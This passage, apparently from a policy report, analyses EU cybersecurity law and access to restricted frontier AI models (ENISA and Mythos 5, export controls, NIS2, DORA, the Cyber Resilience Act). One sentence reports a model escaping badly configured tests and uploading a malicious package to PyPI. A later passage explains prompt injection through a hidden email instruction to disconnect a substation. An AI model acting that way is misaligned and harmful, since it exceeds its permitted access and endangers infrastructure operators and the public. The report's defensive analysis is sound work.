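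ENISA could not start work until the EU had set up a mechanism with suitable safeguards, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. A source quoted in Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* said the priority was to agree the terms. Heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos* adds that the two sides were also negotiating how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems when European bodies used the model. This was reasonable to negotiate because, if a model runs on its developer's servers, the code that an agency asks it to check passes through those servers, along with any flaws the model finds.

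#### The export controls

The US issued its order of 12 June when the terms were not yet settled. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the order was an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The law firm calls it unprecedented for the US government to extend export controls to AI models and to providing access to them.

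The control on access matters most for European defenders. A security team in Warsaw that sends requests to a server in the United States never receives a copy of the model, but under the letter Anthropic still needed a licence to serve that team. The government did not publish the letter at the time, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes, so European users had no official text showing what it covered.

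*Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reported that some early testers, including Dragos and Cisco, kept access to the preview version while ENISA lost out. The agency probably lost only the promise of access, since an ENISA official had confirmed after Anthropic's offer that it did not yet have any. On 14 June the Commission said that measures against the risks of advanced AI should not discriminate against partners. The next day Virkkunen called Europe "an economic opportunity, not a security risk", according to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026).

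By 27 June the US government had cleared Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations (Euronews, *Anthropic cleared to restore Mythos 5 access to certain US organisations*, 2026), and on 30 June it withdrew the letter. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's announcement referred to an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the two models (quoted in Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Diversion means that a product reaches someone other than the approved user. The department could send another letter if its view of those risks changed.

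#### The access ENISA obtained

Bertuzzi wrote in July that ENISA had already gained restricted access through Glasswing, but the Commission first confirmed on 10 September that the agency was testing Mythos 5. That was 104 days after the San Francisco meeting, and the export controls were in force for only 18 of those days. Most of the delay therefore seems to have come from negotiation. The US government may also have influenced the timing after June, because Anthropic at first restored access to Mythos 5 only for American organisations the government had approved.

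ENISA got access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra much faster, within about a week of its release on 3 September. The agency already had access to an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-Cyber (Newman, 2026, *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*), so the two sides presumably had terms to build on.

ENISA may use Mythos 5 only for defence, and it does not have the newer Mythos 5.1. Britain's AI Security Institute did not receive that version either, an insider told Techzine. Neither the Commission nor Anthropic has said which configuration of Mythos 5 ENISA is testing, as The Next Web points out. ENISA would learn less about what attackers could do with the model if its version refuses to write exploits.

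ENISA got access by agreement. The Next Web also presents this access as an early application of Article 55, which is a misreading because the article places duties on providers and gives regulators no access. The Commission had said it would use the AI Office's powers from August if necessary, but has not said whether this pressure made a difference.

### What the Blueprint would contain

The Record calls the Blueprint the plan's most significant measure. It responds to the European Commission's complaint that providers often do not explain who gets access to restricted models or how they decide. The Commission accepts that safety may justify a restriction, but it wants clear criteria and access for European organisations without undue delay.

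#### Who could qualify

The Blueprint should set criteria for different types of organisation and describe how to identify them. The Commission's examples are EU institutions, national authorities, operators of critical infrastructure, cybersecurity companies and researchers. A national authority may want to learn what a model can do, while a power company wants to find the flaws in its own control systems before an attacker does. A small water company may have nobody who can check the model's findings, and would gain more if its security supplier had access instead.

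Software makers and open-source maintainers are not among the examples, although they write the patches. Anthropic included the Linux Foundation in Glasswing from the start. If the Blueprint covered only organisations that run software, a bank that found a flaw in its database could have to wait for a fix from a maker without a comparable tool. Elsewhere in the plan, the Commission suggests that sponsors could make AI models available to open-source maintainers, but sponsors would need the provider's permission to share a restricted model.

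Thousands of organisations operate critical infrastructure in the EU, and a provider might be willing to admit only 50. The Blueprint would then need a way to rank eligible organisations, for example by how many people depend on their services or how many other organisations they protect. A company that monitors the networks of 300 hospitals would rank high on the second measure.

#### Security conditions

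The Blueprint should also include security criteria so that access does not create undue risk, but the Commission does not list them in the plan. They are likely to include a list of named users, strong login checks, records of how people use the model, and rules for storing the results. The results need as much protection as the model, because attackers would want to steal a list of unpatched flaws in a country's power grid.

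A model can also cause damage when its users mean no harm. On 9 September Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had reached the open internet during badly configured tests, The Next Web reported. One of them, Mythos 5, had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. A hospital that tests such a model on a copy of its network has to make sure the copy is isolated.

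The planned testing platform will offer simulated systems on which organisations can test AI safely. According to the European Commission, participants will have to use their own access keys and cover their own costs, so a hospital without access to Mythos could not test it there.

#### A common procedure and early notice

The Commission wants a mechanism to streamline access to restricted models for eligible organisations. Without one, each organisation has to approach each provider separately. A common procedure could let an authority check a power company once and several providers rely on the result. Providers would still make the final decision on access. The plan does not specify who would run the mechanism.

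Through the same mechanism, providers would tell the EU early about planned access programmes, and organisations with access would share what they learned. Early notice could have saved a lot of time in the Mythos case, because the EU was still working out secure arrangements when Anthropic made its offer. With two months' warning, ENISA might have had the contracts, equipment and staff ready. The AI Office should already hear about new models with systemic risk through the notifications required by Article 52, but those are used to classify models, not to plan access.

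#### If access stops

The last part, contingency measures, would define what the EU does if a provider or a foreign authority restricts or withdraws access. The Commission names no specific measures. A hospital group that uses a restricted model to check every software update, for example, could lose the service without warning, as Anthropic's customers did on 12 June. Its security team would need a substitute that it has already tested, a saved copy of the model's findings, and someone who knows which flaws are still open. At EU level, ENISA could keep an up-to-date comparison of substitutes, and AI Factories could host open-weight models.

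A second American supplier would be a weak fallback if the US government caused the interruption. DW reported that OpenAI had also been asked to limit the rollout of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. An open-weight model would avoid that risk but would probably be less capable than the model it replaced.

### Joint procurement

The Commission will also explore joint procurement, in which several public bodies buy something together, as the EU did with Covid-19 vaccines. The Commission raises this option for cases where organisations need timely access to frontier AI "for general use", so it seems to have broad use in mind more than the needs of a small group of vetted defenders.

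One large buyer could probably get better terms than 27 smaller ones. A joint contract could require the provider to give notice before withdrawing a model and limit what it may do with code users submit. The contract could also include later versions, which would be useful to ENISA because it has Mythos 5 but not 5.1.

The Commission mentions using existing funding instruments but gives no budget. Money would not have solved the main problem with Mythos, because Anthropic held the model back over what it could do. A contract would not have helped much in June either, since contracts commonly excuse a supplier when its own government forbids it to deliver.

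### Whether wider access conflicts with the duty to limit misuse

A provider that restricts a model may be doing what Article 55(1)(b) of the AI Act requires, since staged access is one of the safeguards suggested in Measure 5.1 of the Code of Practice. The Commission therefore wants providers to control dangerous models tightly and to let more Europeans use them.

These aims can conflict, because every additional organisation brings more employees and passwords. Suppose each organisation has a 0.5% chance per year of letting a criminal use its access, independently of the others. With 40 organisations, the chance of at least one failure in a year is 1 − 0.995^40, or about 18%. With 200 organisations, it is about 63%. But if strict security conditions cut each organisation's chance to 0.1%, the figure for 200 falls to about 18%.

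In this invented example, good selection criteria let the provider admit five times as many organisations at the same overall risk. Real probabilities would be much harder to estimate, and failures could be linked, for instance if many organisations used the same login software.

Access criteria can also limit the damage from a failure. A power company might get a version that finds flaws but does not write exploits, while a national cybersecurity agency gets the full model. The provider could start with a small group of users, monitor how they use the model, and then admit more.

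Wider access can reduce the risk of misuse, because a flaw that defenders have patched is much less useful to criminals who later get a similar model. A provider could make this argument in its risk assessment, but it is less clear how much weight the AI Office would give it, since the benefit depends on whether people install the patches.

Article 55 allows a provider to admit as many users as it can while keeping the risk acceptable, for example 200 well-vetted organisations. But it does not oblige the provider to admit any of them, and a company could comply just as well, with less work, by turning away every European applicant.

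Choosing users by nationality would be harder to justify. A provider that accepted an American bank and refused a French one with equally good security could hardly cite Article 55 as the reason. It might instead want to avoid the AI Act, which can apply to a model once it is supplied to a European customer. Public criteria would at least make such a refusal easier to spot and challenge, which may be the Blueprint's most useful effect.

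### What the Blueprint cannot do

The Blueprint will only be guidance, so a hospital could not use it to force a provider to grant access. A provider could also apply every criterion and still admit only a few organisations. The Commission will have more influence over companies that want the AI Office to accept staged access as an adequate safeguard, because those companies will have to explain how they choose their users.

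The Blueprint also cannot override foreign export law. If the US government required a licence again, Anthropic would have to comply, whatever it had promised ENISA. The EU could try to negotiate an exemption for trusted partners in advance. The European Commission hopes the Blueprint will be a basis for international cooperation and plans to promote common standards for frontier models in the G7. An exemption would probably protect European defenders better than any contingency plan, but the US government would have to agree to it and might later revoke it.

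Companies could also face several access schemes at once, as they could with evaluations. If the EU, the US, the UK and Japan each required a different application form, security audit and order of priority, a provider with few staff might deal with its home market first and Europe later.

Having no European scheme is also a burden, though, because OpenAI was contacting Member States as well as the Commission, and 27 sets of talks would take more work than one common procedure. The effect on companies will depend largely on whether the Commission accepts checks other governments have already made. If British authorities have vetted a security company with offices in London and Amsterdam, a second full audit for the EU could cause months of delay while improving safety very little.

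## Security duties of critical sectors and banks

The Commission relies mostly on existing legal duties when it asks hospitals, power companies and banks to prepare for AI-assisted attacks. NIS2 requires organisations in critical sectors to protect their systems in proportion to the risk, and DORA does the same in more detail for financial entities. Under both laws, the organisation and then its supervisor must decide how much protection is enough, so the duties can grow as attacks get faster. However, some countries have not yet written the NIS2 duties into national law.

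### Who has duties under NIS2

NIS2, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2022), covers 11 sectors of high criticality and seven other critical sectors. The first group includes energy, transport, health, water, digital infrastructure, public administration and companies that manage IT for others. The second includes food, chemicals, waste, post and much of manufacturing.

Within these sectors, the directive generally applies to medium-sized and larger organisations, meaning those with roughly 50 or more employees, or with a turnover and balance sheet that both exceed €10 million. It covers smaller ones in special cases, for example if they are a country's only provider of a critical service. A water company with 30 employees usually has no duties under NIS2, though an attacker using AI can target it as easily as a large one.

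Large organisations in the 11 sectors of high criticality are "essential entities". So are some others regardless of size, such as central government bodies. All other organisations covered by the rules are "important entities". Both groups have the same basic security duties, but authorities supervise essential entities more closely and can punish them more severely.

| | Essential entities | Important entities |
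|---|---|---|
| Example | A power company with 400 employees | A power company with 100 employees, or a large food producer |
| Supervision | At any time, including random checks and regular audits | After evidence or information that the entity may be breaking the rules |
| Orders | Binding instructions with deadlines; the authority can also appoint a monitoring officer | Binding instructions with deadlines |
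| Fines | Up to at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Up to at least €7 million or 1.4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Last resort | Temporary suspension of a licence, or a temporary ban on the chief executive | None of this kind |

Each Member State sets its own maximum fine, which may be higher than these figures but not lower. For an essential entity in a group with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum must be at least €40 million.

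### The security measures and the board's responsibility

Article 21 requires "appropriate and proportionate" measures and lists ten areas they must cover. Some are technical, such as encryption, access control and vulnerability handling. Others are organisational, such as backups, staff training, supplier security and procedures for checking whether the measures work. Organisations must also report significant incidents, starting with an early warning within 24 hours.

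The directive requires organisations to take account of the state of the art, relevant standards and cost when deciding which measures are "appropriate", but sets no fixed benchmark. Whether a measure is proportionate depends on the organisation's exposure and size, the likelihood of incidents, and the harm they could do to society and the economy.

Article 20, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter IV*, requires management bodies to approve the security measures and oversee how staff carry them out. Their members must take training, and national law must make it possible to hold management bodies liable for infringements.

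A board that has to approve security measures anyway can approve an emergency procedure in advance. Engineers could then install an urgent patch or disconnect a vulnerable machine at any hour without seeking further approval. This could narrow the "Authority Gap" that ENISA describes between fast attacks and slow approvals. The board would remain responsible for choosing a sensible procedure.

### Why banks follow DORA instead

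Banking is one of the sectors in NIS2, but banks get their security duties from DORA. Under Article 4 of NIS2, the directive's rules on security measures, supervision and fines do not apply where a sector-specific law has at least equivalent requirements. DORA is such a law for financial entities under its Article 1(2). Without this rule, a bank might have to satisfy both a financial supervisor and a national cybersecurity authority about the same security measures.

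Like NIS2, DORA makes the board responsible and requires measures that suit the risk, but it is more specific. Financial entities other than the smallest must review their framework for managing IT risk at least once a year, and again after a major incident. They must also keep up with new forms of attack. Detailed rules the Commission adopted under DORA in 2024 require most of them to scan the systems behind critical functions for vulnerabilities at least weekly, and to set their own deadlines for installing patches.

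#### Threat-led penetration testing

Articles 26 and 27 of DORA require some financial entities to undergo threat-led penetration tests at least every three years. In these tests, specialists look for ways into a system, as in an ordinary penetration test, but imitate the attackers most likely to target the particular bank. The authorities select which entities must be tested, mainly based on their importance and risk.

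The bank first chooses which critical functions, such as payments, to test, and the authority checks the choice. An outside specialist then studies which groups might attack the bank and what methods they might use. Testers use those methods against the bank's live systems for at least 12 weeks, and only a few of its employees know about the test. Afterwards the testers and defenders go through the attack together, and the bank draws up a plan to fix the weaknesses.

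Each test starts from current intelligence about attackers, so testers can include AI-assisted attacks without any change in the law. The interval between tests is a bigger problem. A bank that finished a test in early 2026, based on how criminals worked before Mythos, might not need another until 2029. The authority can require more frequent tests if the bank's risk profile justifies it, which is probably the quickest way to bring the testing up to date. NIS2 has no equivalent duty. It requires organisations to have procedures for checking their security measures, but a hospital can meet this requirement with a check much less demanding than a three-month simulated attack.

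#### Technology suppliers

Many banks depend on the same few cloud companies, so one failure could affect them all. Under DORA, the three European supervisory authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets can designate a technology supplier as critical. One of the authorities then becomes the supplier's Lead Overseer and can demand information, carry out inspections and make recommendations.

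The supplier has 60 days to say it will follow a recommendation or explain why it won't. The Lead Overseer can impose daily penalties on a supplier that refuses to cooperate with an investigation, but it can't fine one simply for rejecting a recommendation. If a supplier does reject one, national supervisors can, as a last resort, make banks suspend or end their use of the service. If the supplier is also an essential or important entity under NIS2, its national NIS2 supervisor has to tell the DORA Oversight Forum when it takes action.

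DORA also applies to banks' contracts with suppliers that regulators have not designated as critical, which could include AI developers. A bank that relies on an outside service for a critical function must have a plan for leaving that service without disrupting its business. A bank that used Fable 5 for a critical function should therefore have had a substitute ready when Anthropic switched the model off in June 2026. Organisations under NIS2 have only the general duties to manage supplier risks and plan for business continuity.

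### The provisions behind the plan's requests

In the plan, the European Commission makes five main requests to organisations in critical sectors, banks and their supervisors. Existing law supports some of these requests much better than others.

| Request in the plan | Basis in NIS2 | Basis in DORA | How far the law already requires it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revise risk management for AI-assisted attacks | Article 21: risk analysis, and checks on whether measures work | Articles 6 and 13: yearly review, and monitoring of new threats | Largely |
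| Patch faster | Article 21: vulnerability handling as part of maintenance | Article 9: documented policies on patches and updates | Partly, since most organisations have no fixed deadline |
| Apply basic security hygiene | Article 21: hygiene, training, access control and strong login checks | Articles 9 and 13: protection of systems, and training | Almost entirely |
| Use available AI tools | Article 21: the state of the art, as a factor in choosing measures | Article 25: vulnerability scans and other tests | Only indirectly, since neither law requires AI |
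| Consider AI risk in supervision | Article 31: effective supervision, with priorities based on risk | Article 46: supervision by the financial authorities | As part of a general duty |

The hygiene request adds the least to existing law. It includes hardening (removing functions and connections that a system does not need) and "zero trust" (checking every user and device each time instead of trusting whatever is already inside the network). These measures slow attackers even when no patch exists, so they matter more as zero-days become easier to find.

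The request to use AI tools has the weakest basis. Recital 89 of NIS2 encourages organisations to adopt technologies such as AI where appropriate, but a recital creates no duty. Article 25 also requires Member States to encourage the use of standards without favouring a particular type of technology. A hospital could therefore use other methods to find flaws in its systems. That choice will become harder to defend if cheap AI scanners find flaws that the hospital's methods miss, because such scanners would then be part of the state of the art.

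The Commission suggests that Member States use the NIS Cooperation Group, where national authorities and the Commission meet, to assess together how prepared critical infrastructure is. National authorities could also use this work to agree on what they expect from the organisations they supervise. They can already order security scans of those organisations, and the directive does not stop them from using AI for these scans.

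Article 21(5) of NIS2 gives the Commission a stronger tool that it does not announce in the plan. The Commission can adopt binding technical requirements for any group of essential or important entities, with separate rules for a sector if necessary. It used this power in 2024 for cloud companies, data centres and other digital providers, which must install security patches within a reasonable time. It could set firmer rules for hospitals or power companies without a new directive, although representatives of the Member States would have to examine the draft. A fixed deadline for patching would be easier to enforce, but it could be wrong for equipment that operators cannot safely restart.

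### A power company that patches once a month

The 400-employee power company in the table above might install all its patches on the first Monday of each month. It chose this schedule years ago, when exploits usually took weeks or months to appear, and its auditors approved it.

Three days after one of these Mondays, the maker of the company's remote-access gateway publishes a patch for a serious flaw. Staff log in through the gateway from home, so anyone on the internet can reach it. If an exploit took 60 days to appear, the company would install the patch about a month before the first attack. With AI, attackers have a working exploit in six hours, and the company is exposed for more than three weeks.

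Article 21 has not changed, but most of the factors in it have. An attack in any given month is much more likely, and it could still black out a whole region. Other companies may have found ways to test and install patches faster, which would change the state of the art, and AI tools may have made this cheaper. A monthly schedule that was appropriate for this gateway in 2018 therefore probably no longer is.

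The company does not have to install every patch within six hours. It could close remote access until it has tested the patch, or switch to a spare gateway. A hasty update to the computers that control its turbines might itself cause a blackout. Waiting for planned maintenance could still be appropriate if the company keeps those computers on a separate network and watches the traffic closely.

If the company keeps its old schedule, the supervisor can order it to fix the problem by a certain date. The order turns a general standard into a precise duty for that company. Under Article 32, failing to fix deficiencies after such an order always counts as a serious infringement, which makes a large fine easier to justify.

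The company might object that no law set a patching deadline in days and that it passed its last audit. This objection has some force for an attack in early 2026. After CERT-EU's warning in April and the action plan in July, it would be hard to claim that nobody could have known of the risk. But this flexible standard works only if somebody applies it, because a company that no supervisor inspects can keep patching monthly until it is breached.

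### The EU Cybersecurity Reserve

The Cyber Solidarity Act set up the EU Cybersecurity Reserve to help countries with significant and large-scale incidents when their own capacity runs out. ENISA runs the Reserve, which consists of private security companies that the EU has vetted and hired. National authorities can request its help for an organisation in a critical sector, such as a hospital group shut down by ransomware.

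ENISA tested the Reserve for the first time in its Cyber Europe exercise on 10 and 11 June 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Cyber Europe 2026 tests EU response to large-scale cyber crises*. Over 5,000 people took part. In the scenario, attackers halted cargo in ports and stopped trains at borders, and participants had to follow ENISA's procedures for calling in the Reserve.

Some of the Reserve's services are booked in advance so that experts are available at short notice. If no incident requires them during the booked period, the Act allows the services to be converted into preparedness work. The European Commission "strongly encourages" Member States to use this option for vulnerability scanning, automated penetration testing and risk monitoring, with advice on what to patch.

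For example, the EU might have booked 2,000 hours from a security company, of which countries had used only 500 by the autumn. The company could spend some of the remaining 1,500 checking which hospitals had internet-facing systems with known flaws. This costs little extra and reaches organisations that could not afford such a check.

However, hours spent on scanning are no longer available if a large attack follows, so it would make sense to convert most of them late in the booked period, when there is less time left for an emergency to occur. A scan also only produces a list of flaws. A hospital with two IT staff may already know about more flaws than it can fix, so the advice on patching could be more useful to it than the scan.

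### Countries that have not transposed NIS2

On 28 November 2024, six weeks after the deadline for transposing NIS2, the Commission began infringement proceedings against 23 Member States. It sent 19 of them a reasoned opinion, the second formal step, on 7 May 2025. On 8 July 2026 it referred Ireland, Spain, France and the Netherlands to the Court of Justice and asked for lump-sum fines, plus daily penalties until they comply (MLex, *NIS2 transposition failures by four countries are referred to top EU court*, 2026).

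The Netherlands acted just before the referral. Its Senate approved the law on 7 July, and the law took effect on 15 August (Gemeente.nu, *Cyberbeveiligingswet en Wet weerbaarheid kritieke entiteiten treden op 15 augustus in werking*, 2026). Two days before it took effect, only 2,942 of the 8,000 to 10,000 organisations it covers had registered (Monterie, *Helft organisaties mist deadline registratie Cyberbeveiligingswet*, 2026). Supervisors may therefore need months just to identify the organisations they must supervise.

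France was closer to a law. The National Assembly passed the bill on 17 November by 464 votes to 64 but still had to agree on a joint text with the Senate, according to LCP's *Cybersécurité* (2026). The bill would raise the number of organisations with stricter cybersecurity duties from 500 to between 15,000 and 18,000. They would comply in stages, with a target of the end of 2028, according to Musset's *Les députés adoptent de nouvelles règles pour des milliers d'organisations* (2026). That target is about a year and a half later than the date by which ENISA expects open-weight models to match the frontier models of mid-2026.

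Spain's government approved a draft bill in January 2025, but Brussels Signal's *EU takes France and Spain to court over cybersecurity law delay* (2026) reported that Spain had not yet enacted it. Ireland also still had no law in late August 2026. It faced a penalty of €2.8 million plus daily fines, according to The Irish Times' *Ireland facing €2.8m penalty plus daily fines* (2026).

The delay matters less for banks, because DORA has applied to them directly since January 2025. The plan's advice on patching is meant for Irish banks and private hospitals alike, but only the banks' supervisor can back it with a binding law.

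### The weakest sectors

ENISA's 2026 NIS360 report compares how important each sector of high criticality is with how well it manages cybersecurity. Digital Watch's *ENISA identifies risk zone sectors in EU cybersecurity assessment* lists banking, electricity and telecommunications among the most mature sectors. Aviation, trust services (such as electronic signatures) and financial market infrastructures have moved up to the same level.

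Sectors in the "risk zone" have below-average maturity and weaker protection than their importance calls for. They are health, railways, maritime transport, IT management services, space, public administration, drinking water and wastewater. Gas has started to move out of this group. ENISA attributes the differences between sectors partly to skills shortages and the size of organisations.

Weak security at IT management companies is particularly dangerous because they often have access to their customers' networks. An attacker who breaks into one such company might reach a hundred small organisations at once, including some that NIS2 does not cover.

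Enforcement is also weaker for some of the public bodies in the risk zone. NIS2 lets each Member State decide whether authorities can fine public administrations, and it exempts them from temporary suspensions and management bans. Local governments have duties under NIS2 only where a Member State chooses to include them.

According to ENISA, regulation including NIS2 and DORA has increased investment and led organisations to deal with vulnerabilities and supplier risks. This supports the Commission's view that existing laws work when countries apply them, but it is not conclusive. Banks and power companies also had more money, and banks had strict supervisors long before DORA.

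### The proposed amendments to NIS2

The Commission proposed its amendments to NIS2, COM(2026) 13, on 20 January 2026, together with the revision of the Cybersecurity Act. It says the amendments are meant to simplify compliance. They would clarify which country is responsible for a company, streamline data collection on ransomware attacks, and make it easier to supervise companies that operate in several countries, with ENISA in a stronger coordinating role.

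The Commission wrote these changes before Anthropic announced Mythos, and none of them would require anyone to patch faster. Better supervision across borders could still help with AI-assisted attacks. Authorities could act on one another's findings, and a cloud company with customers in 20 countries would be less likely to face contradictory demands.

By 22 May 2026, the Member States had been examining the proposed revision of the Cybersecurity Act since February but were not due to start on the NIS2 amendments until the end of May, according to the Council of the European Union's *Progress report* (2026). The Parliament had appointed Markéta Gregorová, a Czech member of the Greens, to lead its work on the file. Ireland, which had no NIS2 law of its own, took over the Council's presidency in July and planned to continue the negotiations.

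If the Parliament and the Council agreed on the amendments, all 27 Member States would still have to transpose them before they took effect, because the amendments are themselves a directive.

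## Security of software products and open-source code

From 11 December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers that supply hardware or software in the EU to design it securely, fix its vulnerabilities for years after the sale, and give users the fixes free of charge. But much open-source software has no manufacturer in the legal sense, and for that software the Commission relies on voluntary help.

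### What manufacturers must do

The Act applies to "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. It covers routers, industrial controllers and mobile apps, but not medical devices or cars, because they have their own EU rules.

The first group of requirements concerns the product itself. The manufacturer must assess the risks and design the product to withstand them. According to the text on cyberresilienceact.eu, an independent guide to the law, products must reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities and with secure default settings. A camera that ships with the password "admin" would not meet the requirement for secure default settings. Automatic security updates must also be on by default where they suit the product.

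The second group concerns vulnerability handling after the product goes on sale. Manufacturers must keep a list of the product's software components, test the product regularly, fix flaws without delay and have a policy for coordinated disclosure. Where technically feasible, they must separate security updates from new features, so that customers can get the fixes without the features.

These duties last for a support period of at least five years, unless the product will probably be used for less time, as cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026) explains. A factory controller that normally runs for 15 years needs support for much longer than five years. Manufacturers that breach the essential requirements can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to noze's *Cyber Resilience Act*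 (2026).

AI makes the ban on "known" flaws more demanding. A manufacturer that scans its code with a good AI tool and finds 500 exploitable flaws can't lawfully release the product until it has dealt with them. Manufacturers can't safely avoid the ban by not looking for flaws, because the Act also requires regular testing. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* reports that the Commission, in its July 2026 guidance, expects manufacturers to review whether newly identified threats call for different tests. Once attackers routinely use AI to find flaws, a manufacturer will struggle to justify testing without AI.

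### The wait until December 2027

The Commission relied on these duties in the action plan seventeen months before they fully apply. It calls secure design, timely patching and systematic vulnerability management "essential". It also recommends memory-safe development, which means writing software in languages that prevent a program from reading or changing memory it shouldn't access. This removes a whole class of flaws. The Act does not require any particular language, so manufacturers can secure their products in other ways.

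So far, only the reporting duties apply. If a router maker learns that criminals are exploiting a flaw in its routers, it must report the flaw, but the Act does not yet require the company to fix it.

Many products will never come under the main duties of the Cyber Resilience Act. A product that was on the market before 11 December 2027 falls under them only if someone substantially modifies it later, for example by adding a remote connection that creates new risks. Even then, only the modified part has to comply, according to the Cybersecurity Coalition's *European Commission publishes final Cyber Resilience Act implementation guidance* (2026). A clinic that buys a router in November 2027 and keeps it until 2035 may never be entitled to a patch for it under the Act.

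The deadline still gives manufacturers a reason to start early. A router designed in 2026 will have to comply if the company is still making new units in 2028. But companies have to prepare without much technical certainty, because as of 27 July 2026 the Commission had not listed any harmonised standard under the Act in the EU's Official Journal. No manufacturer could therefore rely on the presumption of conformity that such a standard gives.

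### Whether an AI model counts as a product

The Act has no special category for AI, so the answer depends on how the developer supplies the model.

| What the user gets | Is it a product under the Act? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An AI application installed on a phone or computer | Yes, if supplied commercially | The software runs on the user's side |
| A model used only through a website or API | Usually not | The user only reaches software that runs elsewhere |
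| An online model that an installed app needs for one of its functions | Yes, as part of the app, if the app's maker is responsible for developing it | It counts as "remote data processing" |
| Downloadable model weights | Unclear | The Act defines software as computer code |

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent. The agent is a product under the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) if a company sells it as a program that developers install, but it may fall outside the Act if the company offers it only as a web service. The Act's recitals refer to NIS2 as the law for cloud services, but NIS2 generally covers only medium-sized and larger providers. An AI company with 20 employees that offers its agent only online could therefore fall outside both laws.

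#### Online models inside apps

If a company sells a note-taking app and runs its own model to summarise the notes, the Cyber Resilience Act requires it to secure both, because the app can't produce summaries without the model. If the app instead sends the notes to a model that another company developed independently, the Act doesn't cover that model's servers, but the app's maker still has to assess the risks of the connection.

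A business that builds a downloaded AI model into its app has to check the model and keep it secure as a component of the app. If the business uses a model through a provider's API instead, only the provider can repair it. The law firm CMS argues in *AI in every product* that the choice between an API and an open model makes little legal difference, but this is true only of the business's responsibility for its own product.

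#### Downloadable weights

The European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025) repeat the legal definition of software as "the part of an electronic information system which consists of computer code". A file of AI model weights contains numbers, not instructions, so a developer could argue that it is data, like the dictionary a spelling checker consults. But the numbers determine what the program does, and the Act also covers software components that companies supply separately. Developers usually publish weights with code for running them, which makes it easier to treat the whole package as software.

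No official text seems to settle whether model weights are software, and the January 2026 version of the FAQs has no entry on AI models. Even if weights are software, the Act applies only when someone supplies them as part of a commercial activity. A university that publishes a model for research would normally be outside the Act. A company that gives away weights to attract customers to its paid services might be covered, because under the recitals an intention to make money from other services is a sign of commercial activity.

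The Cyber Resilience Act covers a product's security against attackers, not the harm the product could do to other people. An open-weight model that writes excellent exploits could therefore meet every requirement in the Act. Limiting the model's misuse falls under Article 55 of the AI Act. The Cyber Resilience Act can still reduce the number of flaws in other products that such a model could find.

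### The cybersecurity rule for high-risk AI systems

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. These systems include safety components in power grids and in some regulated products, such as lifts. Providers must protect a system against outsiders who try to change its behaviour, for example by corrupting its training data or giving it inputs designed to cause mistakes. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that Article 15 is about manipulation of a system in use, not theft of the model.

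In the plan, the Commission writes that organisations "must" assess and mitigate risks such as prompt injection in line with the AI Act. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system reads. An assistant that helps control a power grid might read a supplier's email containing a hidden instruction to disconnect a substation.

But the duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet, because the Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the AI Act, postponed them in July 2026. According to the European Commission, the duties for uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including critical infrastructure, now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and the last parts of the Act, which cover AI in products such as lifts, apply from 2 August 2028. Until the duties for critical infrastructure start, the grid operator's own duties under NIS2 are the main legal protection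 against the email in the example.

#### How one set of work can satisfy both laws

Many high-risk AI systems will also be products with digital elements. Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act lets their makers avoid proving the same thing twice. It treats a system as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 on three conditions:

- The product meets the Act's security requirements.
- The manufacturer's vulnerability handling meets them too.
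- The manufacturer's declaration of conformity, the document in which it takes responsibility for compliance, demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 requires.

Ordinary software security is not enough to meet the third condition. The maker of the grid assistant could encrypt every connection and patch every library and still fail it if a hidden instruction in an email can take over the system. Compliance covers only cybersecurity, so the maker has to show accuracy and robustness separately.

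The assessment normally follows the AI Act's procedure, which often lets providers check their own systems. But if the Cyber Resilience Act classes a product as important or critical and requires a stricter check of its cybersecurity, the maker can't avoid that check by relying on self-assessment under the AI Act. Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act doesn't apply to medical devices, which are outside that law, so a hospital's AI diagnostic device has to meet Article 15 of the AI Act directly.

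*Large Language Models as a (Bad) Security Norm* (2025) criticises Article 15 for requiring only "appropriate" cybersecurity, as a standard weaker than the state of the art and inconsistent with the Cyber Resilience Act. This overstates the contrast, since the Cyber Resilience Act also requires "an appropriate level of cybersecurity based on the risks". The practical difference is that the Cyber Resilience Act also specifies what manufacturers must do, such as supplying updates.

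### From discovery to an installed patch

Most of the Commission's requests concern the steps between the discovery of a flaw and the installation of its patch.

| Step | What AI changes | What the Commission wants |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting the flaw to the maker | More reports, and a greater chance that someone else finds the same flaw | Updated national disclosure policies, revised EU guidance, and a review of the international standards |
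| Recording it in a database | Far more entries | A European database that can cope and exchanges data with others |
| Checking and fixing it | More real flaws than staff can handle | EU-wide guidance on what to fix first, and better tools |
| Installing the patch | More patches and less time | The same guidance for users, and joint work by national authorities |

#### National disclosure policies

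Under NIS2, each Member State must have a policy on coordinated vulnerability disclosure and name a national incident response team as coordinator. If a researcher finds a flaw in a heating controller and the manufacturer ignores her emails, the coordinator can contact the manufacturer and help the two sides agree on when to publish the flaw.

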